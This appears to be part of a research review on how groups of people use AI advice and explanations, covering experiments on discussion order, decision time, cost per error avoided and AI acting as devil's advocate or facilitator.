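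*XAI for Group-AI Interaction* (Naiseh, Webb and colleagues, 2024) discusses four problems in designing explanations for groups but doesn't test them in an experiment. One is that group members differ in what they know and how much influence they have. An explanation that is clear to a fraud specialist may be jargon to a new colleague, and the specialist then can't use it to persuade that colleague. The paper suggests offering explanations in several formats.

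Groups can also amplify their members' biases. People may go along with an explanation to avoid conflict, or give everyone's opinion equal weight even when one member knows far more. Naiseh and colleagues worry that specialists will play down their own expertise and defer to the AI even when they have a valid objection. They recommend explanations that show uncertainty and invite criticism, though listing the AI's uncertainties could lead people to reject correct advice.

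Explanations may also damage trust between colleagues. One that contradicts a member's opinion may cause conflict or weaken that person's standing, particularly if the others regard the AI as more objective than anyone in the group. A handler whose colleagues have twice sided with the AI's explanation may not object a third time, even with a good case.

The last problem is that researchers usually evaluate explanations by asking whether individuals find them clear and useful. Naiseh and colleagues argue that researchers studying groups should also look at how members pass an explanation on to one another, how they resolve disagreements about it and who has the power to resolve them. A good first step would be to record how often a lone doubter changes the group's decision when the advice is correct and how often when it is wrong.

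## Discussing before or after seeing the AI's answer: the logic puzzle experiment

Someone who doubts the AI's advice may find it easier to say so if the group has talked before the advice appears. Natali and colleagues varied this order in an experiment with 46 master's students, who solved 19 logic puzzles with help from what looked like a chatbot. Some worked alone, and others worked in teams of four that either discussed each puzzle before seeing the chatbot's answer or saw the answer first. Wrong advice misled teams less often than it misled individuals, the opposite of the result in the recidivism experiment.

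The chatbot was a mock-up, and the researchers had scripted its answer and written rationale for each puzzle. Of the 19 answers, 13 (68.4%) were right. The puzzles included anagrams, deductions, diagrams, and patterns of numbers and letters. In one, students had to pick the pair that did not belong from 11:22, 01:11, 15:51, 16:61 and 22:54. The answer is probably 16:61, because the others are all possible times on a digital clock. The chatbot got this puzzle wrong, but a student who noticed the pattern could have convinced the rest of the team in seconds.

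### Three minutes per puzzle

Everyone began by answering privately and rating their confidence from 1 to 4. The next two minutes depended on the arrangement.

| | First minute | Second minute | Third minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Answer privately | See the AI's answer and reconsider | Continue, then give a final answer |
| Advice-first teams | Answer privately | See the AI's answer and discuss it | Continue, then give a joint answer |
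| Discussion-first teams | Answer privately | Discuss and give a joint answer | See the AI's answer, discuss it and give a final answer |

Twenty-two students worked alone. The paper reports six teams, which fits the total of 46 participants, but its statistics imply seven, of which three were advice-first and four were discussion-first.

For each puzzle, the researchers recorded whether the first human answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. They used a framework for measuring an AI's influence on human judgment, proposed in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). The framework distinguishes automation bias, in which people give up a right answer after wrong advice, from conservatism bias, in which they stay wrong after correct advice.

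These measures are based on how a team's answer changed, so they require a first answer from each team. For discussion-first teams, this was the answer they agreed on before seeing the advice. Advice-first teams had no such answer, so the researchers combined the members' private answers into a vote weighted by confidence.

This makes the two kinds of team hard to compare. If a persuasive teammate talked an advice-first team into the AI's wrong answer, the mistake would be attributed to the AI. In a discussion-first team, that teammate would often have convinced the others before the team gave its first answer.

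### Accuracy and the two errors

| | Individuals | Advice-first teams | Discussion-first teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote of private answers | – | 57.9% | 50.0% |
| After discussion, before the advice | – | – | 57.9% |
| Final answer | 69.1% | 78.9% | 75.0% |

Both kinds of team started less accurate than the AI and ended more accurate, although neither lead over the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.30). Individuals did about as well as the AI. The order of advice and discussion made little difference to final accuracy. Advice-first teams solved an average of 15 puzzles and discussion-first teams solved 14.25.

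The difference between teams and individuals is also uncertain. Overall, teams gave the right final answer 76.7% of the time, 7.6 percentage points more than individuals. Even if every answer is treated as independent, which overstates the evidence, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

Teams showed significantly less automation bias than individuals. Their conservatism bias was similar on average but varied more. Teams that discussed the puzzle before seeing the AI's answer had less automation bias and more conservatism bias than teams that discussed it afterward, so they kept more of their own answers, both right and wrong.

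The paper gives these rates only in charts, and the comparison between the two orders rests on very few cases. Each team saw six wrong recommendations, and could show automation bias only on those where its first answer was right. If first answers were as accurate on those puzzles as on the rest, there were about 10 such cases among the advice-first teams and 14 among the discussion-first teams.

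Team members also reported more trust in the AI afterwards than individuals did (p = 0.028), even though they had followed its wrong advice less often. As in the mushroom game, people's reported trust was a poor guide to how they used the advice.

### Whether peers helped more than the AI

Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers was the most effective way to improve performance. Their main evidence is that teams did better than individuals who had the same AI. But the results from the discussion-first teams, the only ones whose accuracy was measured between the discussion and the AI's answer, are evidence against this conclusion.

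The weighted votes of those four teams contained 38 errors. A minute of discussion removed 6 of them, and seeing the AI's answer and discussing it removed another 13, leaving 19. After discussion alone, the teams' accuracy was 57.9%, below the 69.1% that individuals reached with the AI.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's answer either, because the last minute combined that answer with more discussion. The teams might have found some of those 13 errors by talking for another minute without the AI. To separate the two effects, the experiment would have needed teams that never saw the advice. The results are more consistent with discussion and advice working well together than with discussion mattering more.

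The order of the AI's mistakes could explain the teams' success. To build trust, the researchers made the AI's first nine answers correct and put all six errors among the last ten. A team that followed the AI on the first nine puzzles, then ignored it and got 57.9% of the rest right by itself, would solve 14.8 of the 19, or 78%, which is about what the teams achieved. They could have done this well by losing trust in the AI at the right time, without judging any single recommendation. The rise in reported trust counts against this explanation, but only an experiment with the errors in random order could rule it out.

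### Larger gains for weaker performers

People and teams who started with lower scores improved more. The correlation between starting accuracy and improvement was −0.55 (p = 0.002). The slope was −0.43, so someone who started 20 points behind another person would tend to finish about 11 points behind. Natali and colleagues describe the AI as a performance leveller.

Weaker performers did not necessarily use the advice more wisely. Suppose everyone adopts the AI's answer on a share f of the puzzles, whether or not their own answer is right. Someone with starting accuracy x can then expect:

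improvement = f(0.684 − x)

The slope is −f, so adopting the AI's answer on a random 43% of puzzles would produce the observed slope. Weaker performers gain more because the AI's answers are a bigger improvement over their own. But the teams went from below the AI's accuracy to above it, which random adoption can't explain. They must have gained something from discussion, from choosing when to follow the AI, or from the convenient order of its mistakes.

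### Why the recidivism groups behaved differently

The results may conflict with those of the recidivism experiment partly because the two studies counted different things. Chiang and colleagues counted every final answer that matched wrong advice, while Natali and colleagues counted only cases where the first answer had been right.

The puzzle solvers, unlike the recidivism groups, had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, even in the advice-first teams. Early commitment may help doubters by giving them a considered answer to defend, but it was not enough to protect the mushroom pairs who had no explanations.

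The puzzle teams always saw a rationale, so their result fits that of the mushroom pairs who saw explanations. But Natali and colleagues had no teams without rationales, so they cannot show that the rationales caused this result. Cohen and colleagues compared individuals with and without rationales, and found that rationales helped on verbal logic questions but not on visual puzzles. The teams' 19 puzzles included both kinds.

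The chatbot's first nine answers were all correct, but the researchers also deliberately gave four of them weak rationales. An attentive team would have had reason to distrust the chatbot's reasoning before its first mistake. That distrust might have protected the team from later errors, but it could also have led them to reject good advice.

The most likely reason for the difference is still that people can prove the answer to a puzzle but not a prediction about reoffending, though neither experiment tested this.

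### Whether discussing first makes a team stubborn

Natali and colleagues suspect that discussing first encouraged groupthink, in which members value agreement over getting the answer right, and led teams to dismiss the AI. Higher confidence could be part of the reason. When Cohen and colleagues asked people to solve visual puzzles alone and then showed them conflicting advice, the odds of adopting the AI's answer were 42% lower for each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale. If agreeing with three teammates raised a student's confidence by two points, the odds would fall by about two thirds.

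Discussion-first teams had only one minute to consider the AI's answer, while advice-first teams had two. A discussion-first team that needed 90 seconds to follow a rationale would look stubborn when it had run out of time. Natali and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their design cannot separate the effect of order from that of the deadline.

The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel*, made up of experienced trivia players, also discussed first and were not especially stubborn. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7% after they saw the two AIs' answers and explanations. However, in about half the cases they began with no answer or one they weren't confident in, so they often had no firm answer to give up.

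The quiz also suggests that teams may use explanations less than designers hope. One of the researchers reviewed recordings of the matches and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised their answers. Teams cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0% and the explanations in only 4.4%. Explanations may still have influenced teams without being mentioned. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers more often.

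*First Impressions* (2026) also found that AI has more influence when it comes first. AI summaries of product reviews swayed people most when they appeared before the reviews, and much less once people had read other customers' opinions. Those who read the reviews first were in a similar position to a team member who hears colleagues' opinions before the AI's, although they weren't in a group.

Early help can be useful when it consists of information. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes studies by Gürkan and Yan of a chatbot that gave teams extra facts relevant to their decision. The chatbot improved information sharing and decisions most when it contributed early in the discussion. Team members can combine early facts with what they already know, whereas an early recommendation may end the discussion before they share that knowledge. Teams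 might therefore do best if they see the facts behind the AI's advice at the start and its recommendation only after they have discussed the case, though none of these experiments tried that.

### Delayed advice for people deciding alone

Delaying advice changes the errors people make even when they work alone. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. None of the delays significantly improved overall accuracy compared with showing everything at once.

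In one experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's answer with the photographs or had to press a key to see it. When they had to press a key, they did so on 26.5% of the pairs, probably those they were unsure about, and then tended to follow the answer. Having to ask made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right, because they sometimes went without advice that would have corrected them. It seemed to make them a little more accurate when the AI was wrong, but that difference was not significant by itself.

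In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for its score of how similar the two faces were. They asked for the score on only 12.6% of pairs and were less likely to follow the AI when they did. Kokje and colleagues infer that people ask for advice when they are undecided and for supporting detail when they already doubt the advice. A similarity score explains very little, though, and a written reason might have persuaded more people.

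The last experiment was closer to the discussion-first arrangement. Its 86 participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They were right 93.2% of the time, compared with about 92.3% when the advice appeared with the photographs. Both were significantly higher than accuracy without advice.

The errors shifted in the opposite direction from those in the experiment where people had to ask for advice. Under-reliance fell from about 6.0% to 4.3%, but when the AI was wrong, people's final answers matched its answer 38% of the time, up from 28%. Kokje and colleagues nevertheless report that over-reliance fell, because they counted only cases where people saw the wrong advice and accepted it. Those cases account for 12 of the 38 percentage points. In the other 26, people made the same mistake as the AI on their own, without seeing any advice.

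The figures for wrong advice are uncertain because each person saw only three wrong AI answers in each arrangement. But they indicate a weakness in showing advice only when it contradicts the person's answer. A claims handler who makes the same mistake as the AI gets no warning, and would need a colleague to notice the error.

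## How much time explanations and discussion take

Catching errors takes time, which can be measured as decision time or person-minutes. Decision time runs from seeing a case to giving the final decision. Person-minutes are decision time in minutes multiplied by the number of people deciding. If three handlers spend nine minutes on a claim, the customer waits nine minutes and the company pays for 27 person-minutes of work.

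### What the clock includes

A group's decision time consists of reading the case, reading the explanation, talking, and reaching agreement. Members can read at the same time, but the discussion may have to wait for the slowest reader. If three members need 5, 10 and 30 seconds to read an explanation and everyone waits for the slowest, the explanation takes 90 person-seconds, of which only 45 are reading.

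Studies differ in which parts of the task they time. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, the written explanation appeared word by word and the timer started only after the last word, so the reported times leave out much of the reading. The interview study *Better Together?* gave individuals and groups the same 40 minutes with the explanations, so it can't show how much time discussion adds.

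In *Is That Clear?* (2026), some participants answered clarifying questions from a language model before it responded. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the response, compared with 81 seconds for people who had answered no questions, and they also evaluated it faster. These times don't include answering the questions, so the whole task may not have been quicker.

Those participants sped up on wrong responses as well as right ones. They may have understood the responses better or checked them less. Long times are also ambiguous, because a slow group may be checking carefully, struggling to understand the explanation, or waiting for someone to reply. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who took longer after seeing AI advice changed their estimates more. But the researchers warn against concluding that extra thought caused the change, since moving the slider to a new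 estimate also takes time.

### Pairs planning a trip

In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) timed 256 people who planned trips in pairs. For each of three trips, a pair had to choose the best of ten routes based on time and cost. An AI recommended a route for each trip and was right for two of the three.

Simple trips involved four factors, such as the fare and the travel time, while complex trips involved eight, including weather and traffic. The researchers also varied uncertainty by giving some pairs exact information and others only ranges or probabilities for factors like traffic. They randomly assigned 32 pairs to each of the four combinations of complexity and uncertainty.

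Partners first answered alone and then discussed their answers in a chat. Next they saw the AI's recommendation and talked until they agreed, with no time limit. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju do not describe any explanation given with the recommendation, so their timings apply to pairs discussing unexplained advice.

| | Simple | Complex | Exact information | Uncertain information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
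| Individuals' first answers correct | 76% | 55% | 87% | 45% |
| Pairs' final answers correct | 79% | 62% | 91% | 51% |
| Time to first answer | 389 s | 376 s | 373 s | 392 s |
| Time from advice to final answer | 94 s | 100 s | 91 s | 108 s |
| Total decision time | 483 s | 477 s | 464 s | 500 s |
| Reported group efficiency | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Pairs with uncertain information took an extra 17 seconds after seeing the advice (p = 0.01), which was the only reliable difference in time. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju suggest that uncertainty gave partners more to disagree about. Complexity made no clear difference to time, although in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) people took 76 seconds on complex decisions and 54 seconds on simple ones.

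The time until the first answer and the time after the advice add up to the total, give or take a second. The partners' first discussion has no separate time, so either one of the two parts includes it or the total omits it. Readers therefore can't tell from these figures how long people spent thinking alone and how long they spent talking. The figures also exclude the time people spent in an online lobby waiting for a partner.

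### Whether complexity made pairs more efficient

Salimzadeh and Gadiraju defined efficiency as accuracy divided by time in minutes. They report that pairs were more efficient on complex trips and less efficient with uncertain information. They suggest that complex trips led partners to pool their knowledge and discuss the options more thoroughly.

The averages support the result for uncertainty but not for complexity. On complex trips, accuracy was 17 percentage points lower and pairs saved only six seconds. Average accuracy divided by average total time was 0.098 per minute for simple trips and 0.078 for complex ones, so complexity appears to lower efficiency. It was 0.118 with exact information and 0.061 with uncertain information.

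These values are larger than the reported ones. Dividing them by three, as if the researchers had used the time for all three trips, gives the reported 0.04 and 0.02 for uncertainty. For complexity, it gives 0.033 and 0.026, which is still a decrease. Averaging each pair's efficiency can give a different result from dividing the averages, but accurate pairs would have had to be unusually fast on complex trips to reverse the decrease.

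Efficiency, measured as accuracy divided by minutes spent, is a poor goal because it rewards haste. A pair that took ten seconds to pick one of the ten routes at random would be right 10% of the time and score 0.6 per minute, about six times the score of the pairs who planned simple trips.

Pairs spent about 3.3 person-minutes per trip after seeing the advice, and final answers were about 5 percentage points more accurate than individuals' first answers. That is roughly 65 person-minutes for each additional correct answer, or more if some of the gain came from the first discussion.

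With uncertain information, pairs spent almost 17 person-minutes per trip and chose correctly 51% of the time, while accepting every AI recommendation would have been correct 67% of the time. With exact information, pairs chose correctly 91% of the time, so they had good reason not to leave the choice to the AI.

### How long people spend on an explanation

Explanations take time to read, but people read some much more closely than others. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out. Each participant judged 15 students, answering once before seeing the AI's answer and again afterwards. The AI was correct for 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw which facts had counted most towards the AI's answer, shown as highlighting,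 a bar chart or text.

The second decision took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart, and 4.0 times as long with text. The decision took about half as long when the AI agreed with the person's first answer as when it disagreed.

As a test, the researchers had hidden an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong option. Of those who saw the test, 87% failed it. Everyone's first answer on that case had matched the AI's, so they had little reason to read on. In a group, three handlers who have all made the same mistake as the AI may barely read its explanation, although reading it closely might be their best chance of finding the error.

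When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched in 48% of cases where the AI was right and 34% where it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly below the AI's 73%.

People were not more accurate when they took more time. They were right 75.1% of the time when they made the second decision in under two seconds, and 66.8% when they took more than 20. They may have been slower on harder cases, so this doesn't show that careful reading made them less accurate. But text explanations, which took the longest to read, did little to help people without experience of AI tell good advice from bad. When the AI disagreed with these people, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if it was right and 73% if it was wrong.

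*AI Knows Best?* provides times for 47 trained tutors and 48 other people who judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively.

| | Tutors' time | Tutors' accuracy | Others' time | Others' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.7 s | 69.6% | 7.2 s | 71.4% |
| AI advice only | 5.9 s | 70.3% | 6.9 s | 74.2% |
| Advice with written reasoning | 10.3 s | 72.6% | 11.9 s | 74.8% |
| Advice with highlighting | 11.1 s | 70.7% | 12.6 s | 76.2% |
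| Advice with both | 11.9 s | 72.9% | 12.1 s | 76.8% |

The table shows that people working with AI spent more time only when the advice came with an explanation, although the researchers concluded that working with AI took more time in general. A second explanation added little more time, perhaps because people skimmed one of the two.

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Written reasoning added 4.5 seconds to each of the tutors' decisions. If their 2.3-point gain in accuracy was real, they spent only about three extra minutes for each error avoided. But the AI alone was right 80% of the time, more often than either group was with any form of help.

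### Decisions under time pressure

The best way to present advice can change when people have to hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), 316 people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to the aliens' symptoms. Some saw the AI's recommendation and a brief explanation at the start, and others saw both only after giving a first answer.

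Without time pressure, early and late advice produced similar results. People took 76 seconds per puzzle with early advice and 79 with late advice. Other participants had an on-screen clock and a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle. They took 41 seconds with early advice and 55 with late advice. Over-reliance was 59% with early advice and 44% with late advice, counting cases where people followed advice that was acceptable but not the best. Accuracy was similar, at 74% and 76%.

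Swaroop and colleagues conclude that early advice offered the better balance of speed and accuracy under pressure, but that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Late advice added about 23 minutes over 100 puzzles. If it really improved accuracy by two percentage points, avoiding each error took about 12 extra minutes, which would be well worth it in a hospital.

Delaying the advice may also suit some people better than others. In an exploratory analysis of participants who saw a mixture of arrangements under time pressure, those prone to over-reliance scored 55% on hard puzzles with early advice and 70% with late advice. The others did about equally well with early or late advice, but were faster with early advice.

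A deadline can make people rush even when they have time left. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, paid 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. With no time limit, participants took 30 seconds to answer. When they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn a bonus, they took about 20 and were less accurate. The short stages in the logic puzzle experiment may have put similar pressure on teams.

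Haduong and Smith also tried deducting 80 cents for each wrong answer. Participants then spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. People had been right only about 55% of the time on such reviews without AI, so they may have had little to gain from thinking longer.

### The cost of avoiding an error

Since de Brito Duarte gives no decision times for the mushroom experiment, the following calculation uses invented numbers. An insurance company has 100 claims and an AI that is right about 80 of them. Reading a claim takes four minutes, and reading an explanation takes one more. Three handlers discuss each claim for three minutes without an explanation and four minutes with one.

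| Who decides | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Errors per 100 claims | Minutes per claim | Person-minutes per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0% | 100% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| One handler, advice only | 10% | 60% | 20 | 4 | 400 |
| One handler, with explanation | 5% | 55% | 15 | 5 | 500 |
| Three handlers, advice only | 5% | 70% | 18 | 7 | 2,100 |
| Three handlers, with explanation | 5% | 30% | 10 | 9 | 2,700 |

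A slower arrangement is worthwhile if an error costs more than:

added person-minutes ÷ errors avoided

For one handler, the explanation prevents 5 errors and adds 100 person-minutes, so it is worth using if preventing an error is worth more than 20 person-minutes. For three handlers, it prevents 8 errors and adds 600 person-minutes, so preventing an error must be worth more than 75 person-minutes. The explanation prevents more errors in the group, but it takes more time per error prevented because three people have to read and discuss it.

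Adding colleagues is much more expensive than adding an explanation. Moving from one handler with an explanation to three avoids 5 errors for 2,200 person-minutes, or 440 per error. If a handler's time costs a dollar a minute, the cheapest choice is:

- the AI alone when an error costs less than $100;
- one handler with an explanation when it costs between $100 and $440;
- three handlers with an explanation when it costs more than $440.

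Handlers who see only the advice are never the cheapest choice in this example, because one makes as many errors as the AI alone and three make more errors than one handler who also sees an explanation.

The case for the group depends heavily on how often the handlers reject correct advice. If the explanation also led the three handlers to reject 10% of correct advice instead of 5%, they would make 14 errors instead of 10. That is only one fewer than a single handler with an explanation would make, and that one error would have to cost more than $2,200 to justify the extra time.

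Human review is also less useful when the AI is more accurate. Suppose the AI were right about 95% of claims and the handlers' rates of over-reliance and under-reliance stayed the same. The AI alone would make 5 errors per 100 claims, while three handlers with an explanation would make about 6 and one handler with an explanation between 7 and 8. Reviewing every claim would then take more time and add errors. A company might still want people to decide, for instance because the law requires it or because some errors are much worse than others.

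The company could save time by sending a claim to three handlers only when the first handler disagrees with the AI. In the original example, one handler with an explanation disagrees on 13 claims, rightly on 9 and wrongly on 4. The group could correct those 4 errors, but it would never see the 11 claims on which the handler accepted wrong advice. To catch such errors, the company could instead choose claims by how much a mistake would cost. A claim on which a mistake would cost $5,000 would then go to three people even if the first handler and the AI agreed.

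## When the AI argues or moderates in the discussion

An explanation shown beside the AI's advice stays the same however the group responds to it. A language model can join the discussion and answer an argument, ask a quiet member for an opinion or summarise what people have said. Researchers have tried several such roles since 2024. All of them changed how groups talked, but only some improved their decisions.

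### A devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against a position to test it, whether or not they disagree with it. People often play this role half-heartedly because they don't believe what they're arguing, and they may worry that colleagues will dislike them for it. Chiang and colleagues thought a language model might do better. In 2024 they tested one in this role. The task was predicting whether defendants would reoffend, where they had already found that groups relied too much on AI advice.

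The 350 participants formed 120 groups, which started with three members, though some shrank to two. For each of eight defendants, members made their own predictions, saw one from an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case and answered again. The majority's final answer counted as the group's.

The researchers deliberately made RiskComp flawed by training it without Black defendants who had fewer than ten earlier adult crimes. In the experiment, it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others.

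In some groups, the language model GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate, opposing either RiskComp's prediction or the answer most members had first given. It either posted three short criticisms at the start of the discussion or replied throughout. The version that opposed RiskComp and replied throughout challenged people only when they analysed the case and agreed with RiskComp. The remaining groups had no devil's advocate.

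Of the four versions, only this one made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. Accuracy rose by 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about 7 percentage points for a right-or-wrong outcome. The evidence is weak (p = 0.047), and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four versions. The gain also came mainly from the kinds of defendants that RiskComp's training data included, so the devil's advocate did little to expose the flaw. One of the criticisms raised the possibility that RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but GPT-3.5 had no information about the training data and could not confirm it.

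No version significantly reduced over-reliance compared with no devil's advocate. The versions that kept replying may have done better than those that commented only at the start (p = 0.063). Three opening criticisms of RiskComp seemed, if anything, to make groups follow its correct advice more often (p = 0.062). Groups may have found the criticisms easy to answer and become surer of the advice.

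A devil's advocate of this kind opposes both correct and wrong advice, so it can help a lone doubter persuade the others whether or not the doubter is right.

Groups with the most successful version of the devil's advocate wrote about 200 more words than groups without one. Their members didn't report significantly more effort or frustration, but they gave their own performance the lowest ratings. They also found their teammates' contributions less useful (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate). If a company had chosen a version by asking staff how well the discussion went, it would probably have rejected the one that helped.

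When GPT-3.5 argued against the majority, it had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. Chiang and colleagues suggest that it was not persuasive enough to change the majority's mind, or that its challenges made people less confident and less willing to talk. Newer models may be more persuasive.

### Speaking for a junior member

The members of those groups were equals. A junior claims handler who disagrees with three senior colleagues risks more, particularly if they help decide the junior's pay.

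*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) recreated this situation with 96 people in South Korea. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one randomly chosen "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured a safe choice and the junior's favoured a bold one. The juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. Each group then chose a team leader in one online discussion and a contractor in another.

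Every group had AI support in one of its two discussions. In 12 groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages. In the other 12, it did the same, but the junior could also send it objections privately, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this private channel, so they couldn't tell which objections came from the junior.

| Juniors' experience | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments and private channel |
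|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors were happier with the discussion when the AI argued independently. The private channel, which was meant to protect them, made them feel less safe and more excluded. They typed more with it, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

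The interviews suggest why the channel failed. Juniors watched the seniors dismiss the juniors' own arguments when the AI posted them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The AI also posted only after every eighth message, by which time the discussion could have moved on, and one junior found its wording too formal. A faster channel that kept the junior's own words might work better, though the seniors could then guess more easily who had written them.

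Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, and Lee and colleagues describe them as largely unchanged by the AI. The tasks had no right answer, so a change would not have shown that decisions had improved. The ratings are also uncertain because each arrangement had only 12 juniors. But the seniors' reaction is consistent with the failure of the devil's advocate that opposed the majority. People may find it easy to dismiss an objection that no colleague supports.

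### Getting everyone's facts into the discussion

An AI can also facilitate the discussion without taking a side, for instance by asking quiet members to speak and keeping track of the arguments. Researchers often test facilitators with a hidden-profile task, in which each member holds facts the others lack and the group must combine them to find the best answer.

Suppose three handlers all know that a customer was in debt and had recently raised the insured amount, two facts that suggest the claim is fraudulent. Each also knows one fact, which the others don't, that suggests it is genuine. One has read an electrician's report of faulty wiring, another knows that the customer was abroad, and the third has spoken to a neighbour who saw sparks. Each handler therefore knows two facts for fraud and one against, although the group as a whole knows two for and three against. If only two of them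 mention their private fact, the group will have heard two facts on each side.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave 281 groups of five a larger task of this kind. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city. With one point for each advantage and minus one for each drawback, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 and its nearest rival, Myloria, scored 2. But each member saw only some of the facts, and those gave Myloria 3 points and Eldoron 1 or 2, so everyone started with a reason to prefer Myloria.

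Some groups had no facilitator, and others saw a single message asking everyone to share what they knew. The rest had either a person or GPT-4o as facilitator, and neither had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

| | No facilitator | One message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
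|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, but they were no more likely to choose Eldoron, the right choice. Eldoron was chosen by 23% of groups with the AI facilitator and 31% of groups without one. This difference could easily be chance, since its margin of error is roughly 15 points with about 70 groups in each condition. Even allowing for that margin, the AI facilitator is unlikely to have raised the share of right choices by more than about 7 points.

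The groups struggled mainly to use the facts. The facts mentioned favoured Eldoron in 63% of the groups with an AI facilitator, yet only 23% chose it. An extra point for Myloria was associated with nearly twice as large a shift in the group's choice as an extra point for Eldoron. This is only a correlation, but members may have given more weight to facts that supported their first preference.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got better results with an AI facilitator that also knew none of the facts. They asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three candidates for a university post. After each new message, GPT-5 rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for a different candidate. It did one of these only if the rating was above 70 out of 100. In some groups its messages appeared in the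 shared chat, and in others each member received private messages.

All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with either kind of facilitator, compared with 32.6% of groups without one (p = 0.009 for the two kinds combined). Córdova and colleagues suggest that the facilitator's design may explain why it improved decisions when the earlier one had not. The later facilitator argued against early agreement in addition to collecting facts, and it spoke only when the discussion seemed to need it.

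But their task was also easier. Participants were told that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so anyone with the facts could prove the answer by counting, while the groups choosing a city had to judge how much each fact mattered. Each member's information also pointed to a different candidate, so one of the three members should have favoured the right candidate from the start. Participants also earned a bonus for a correct unanimous decision, while the people choosing a city received a flat payment. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

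The size of the improvement also depends on what counts as a correct decision. Alsobay and colleagues counted the majority's choice, while Córdova and colleagues required all three members to choose the right candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so the facilitator may have helped partly by winning over the last dissenter in groups whose majority was already right. Groups with private facilitators mentioned hardly more of the six private facts about the best candidate than groups without a facilitator (1.9 versus 1.7), while groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3. Even so, groups with private facilitators did just as well as those with a shared one.

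Participants rated the shared facilitator higher than the private one on almost every question, and some with private facilitators disliked that each member received different messages. In the city experiment, some people welcomed a reminder to speak, but one felt singled out. Participants in that experiment also thought the AI was better than human facilitators at drawing out information, but more distracting.

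### An AI member with facts of its own

In Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, the AI had facts about the decision itself. The 81 student teams chose a pilot for an airline, again in a hidden-profile task. Members talked face to face for up to 30 minutes, and 56 of the teams could also type messages to Alex, a chatbot based on ChatGPT.

In half of those 56 teams, Alex worked with three people and had all the facts those people held between them. In the other half, Alex worked with two people and had only the facts a third person would have held. The remaining 25 teams had three people and no AI.

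Teams with the fully informed Alex made more accurate decisions than teams without AI. They relied less on their first preferences and on facts everyone already knew. However, an AI with all the facts can identify the best candidate by itself, so these teams only had to recognise and accept a good answer.

Teams with the partly informed Alex did no better than teams without AI, even though it had facts they needed. Its facts, like each person's, favoured the wrong candidate, so its recommendation could reinforce the members' mistake. It also had some facts that nobody else could confirm. Zercher and colleagues had expected that people might mistake such facts for errors, and found that these teams distrusted the AI and made poorer use of its information.

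Most workplaces probably have something closer to a partly informed AI. An insurance company's AI may have the policy records but not what a customer said on the phone. Claims handlers then need to use the facts it provides but ignore its recommendation, which is difficult if they don't know what information it lacks.

### When the AI talks most

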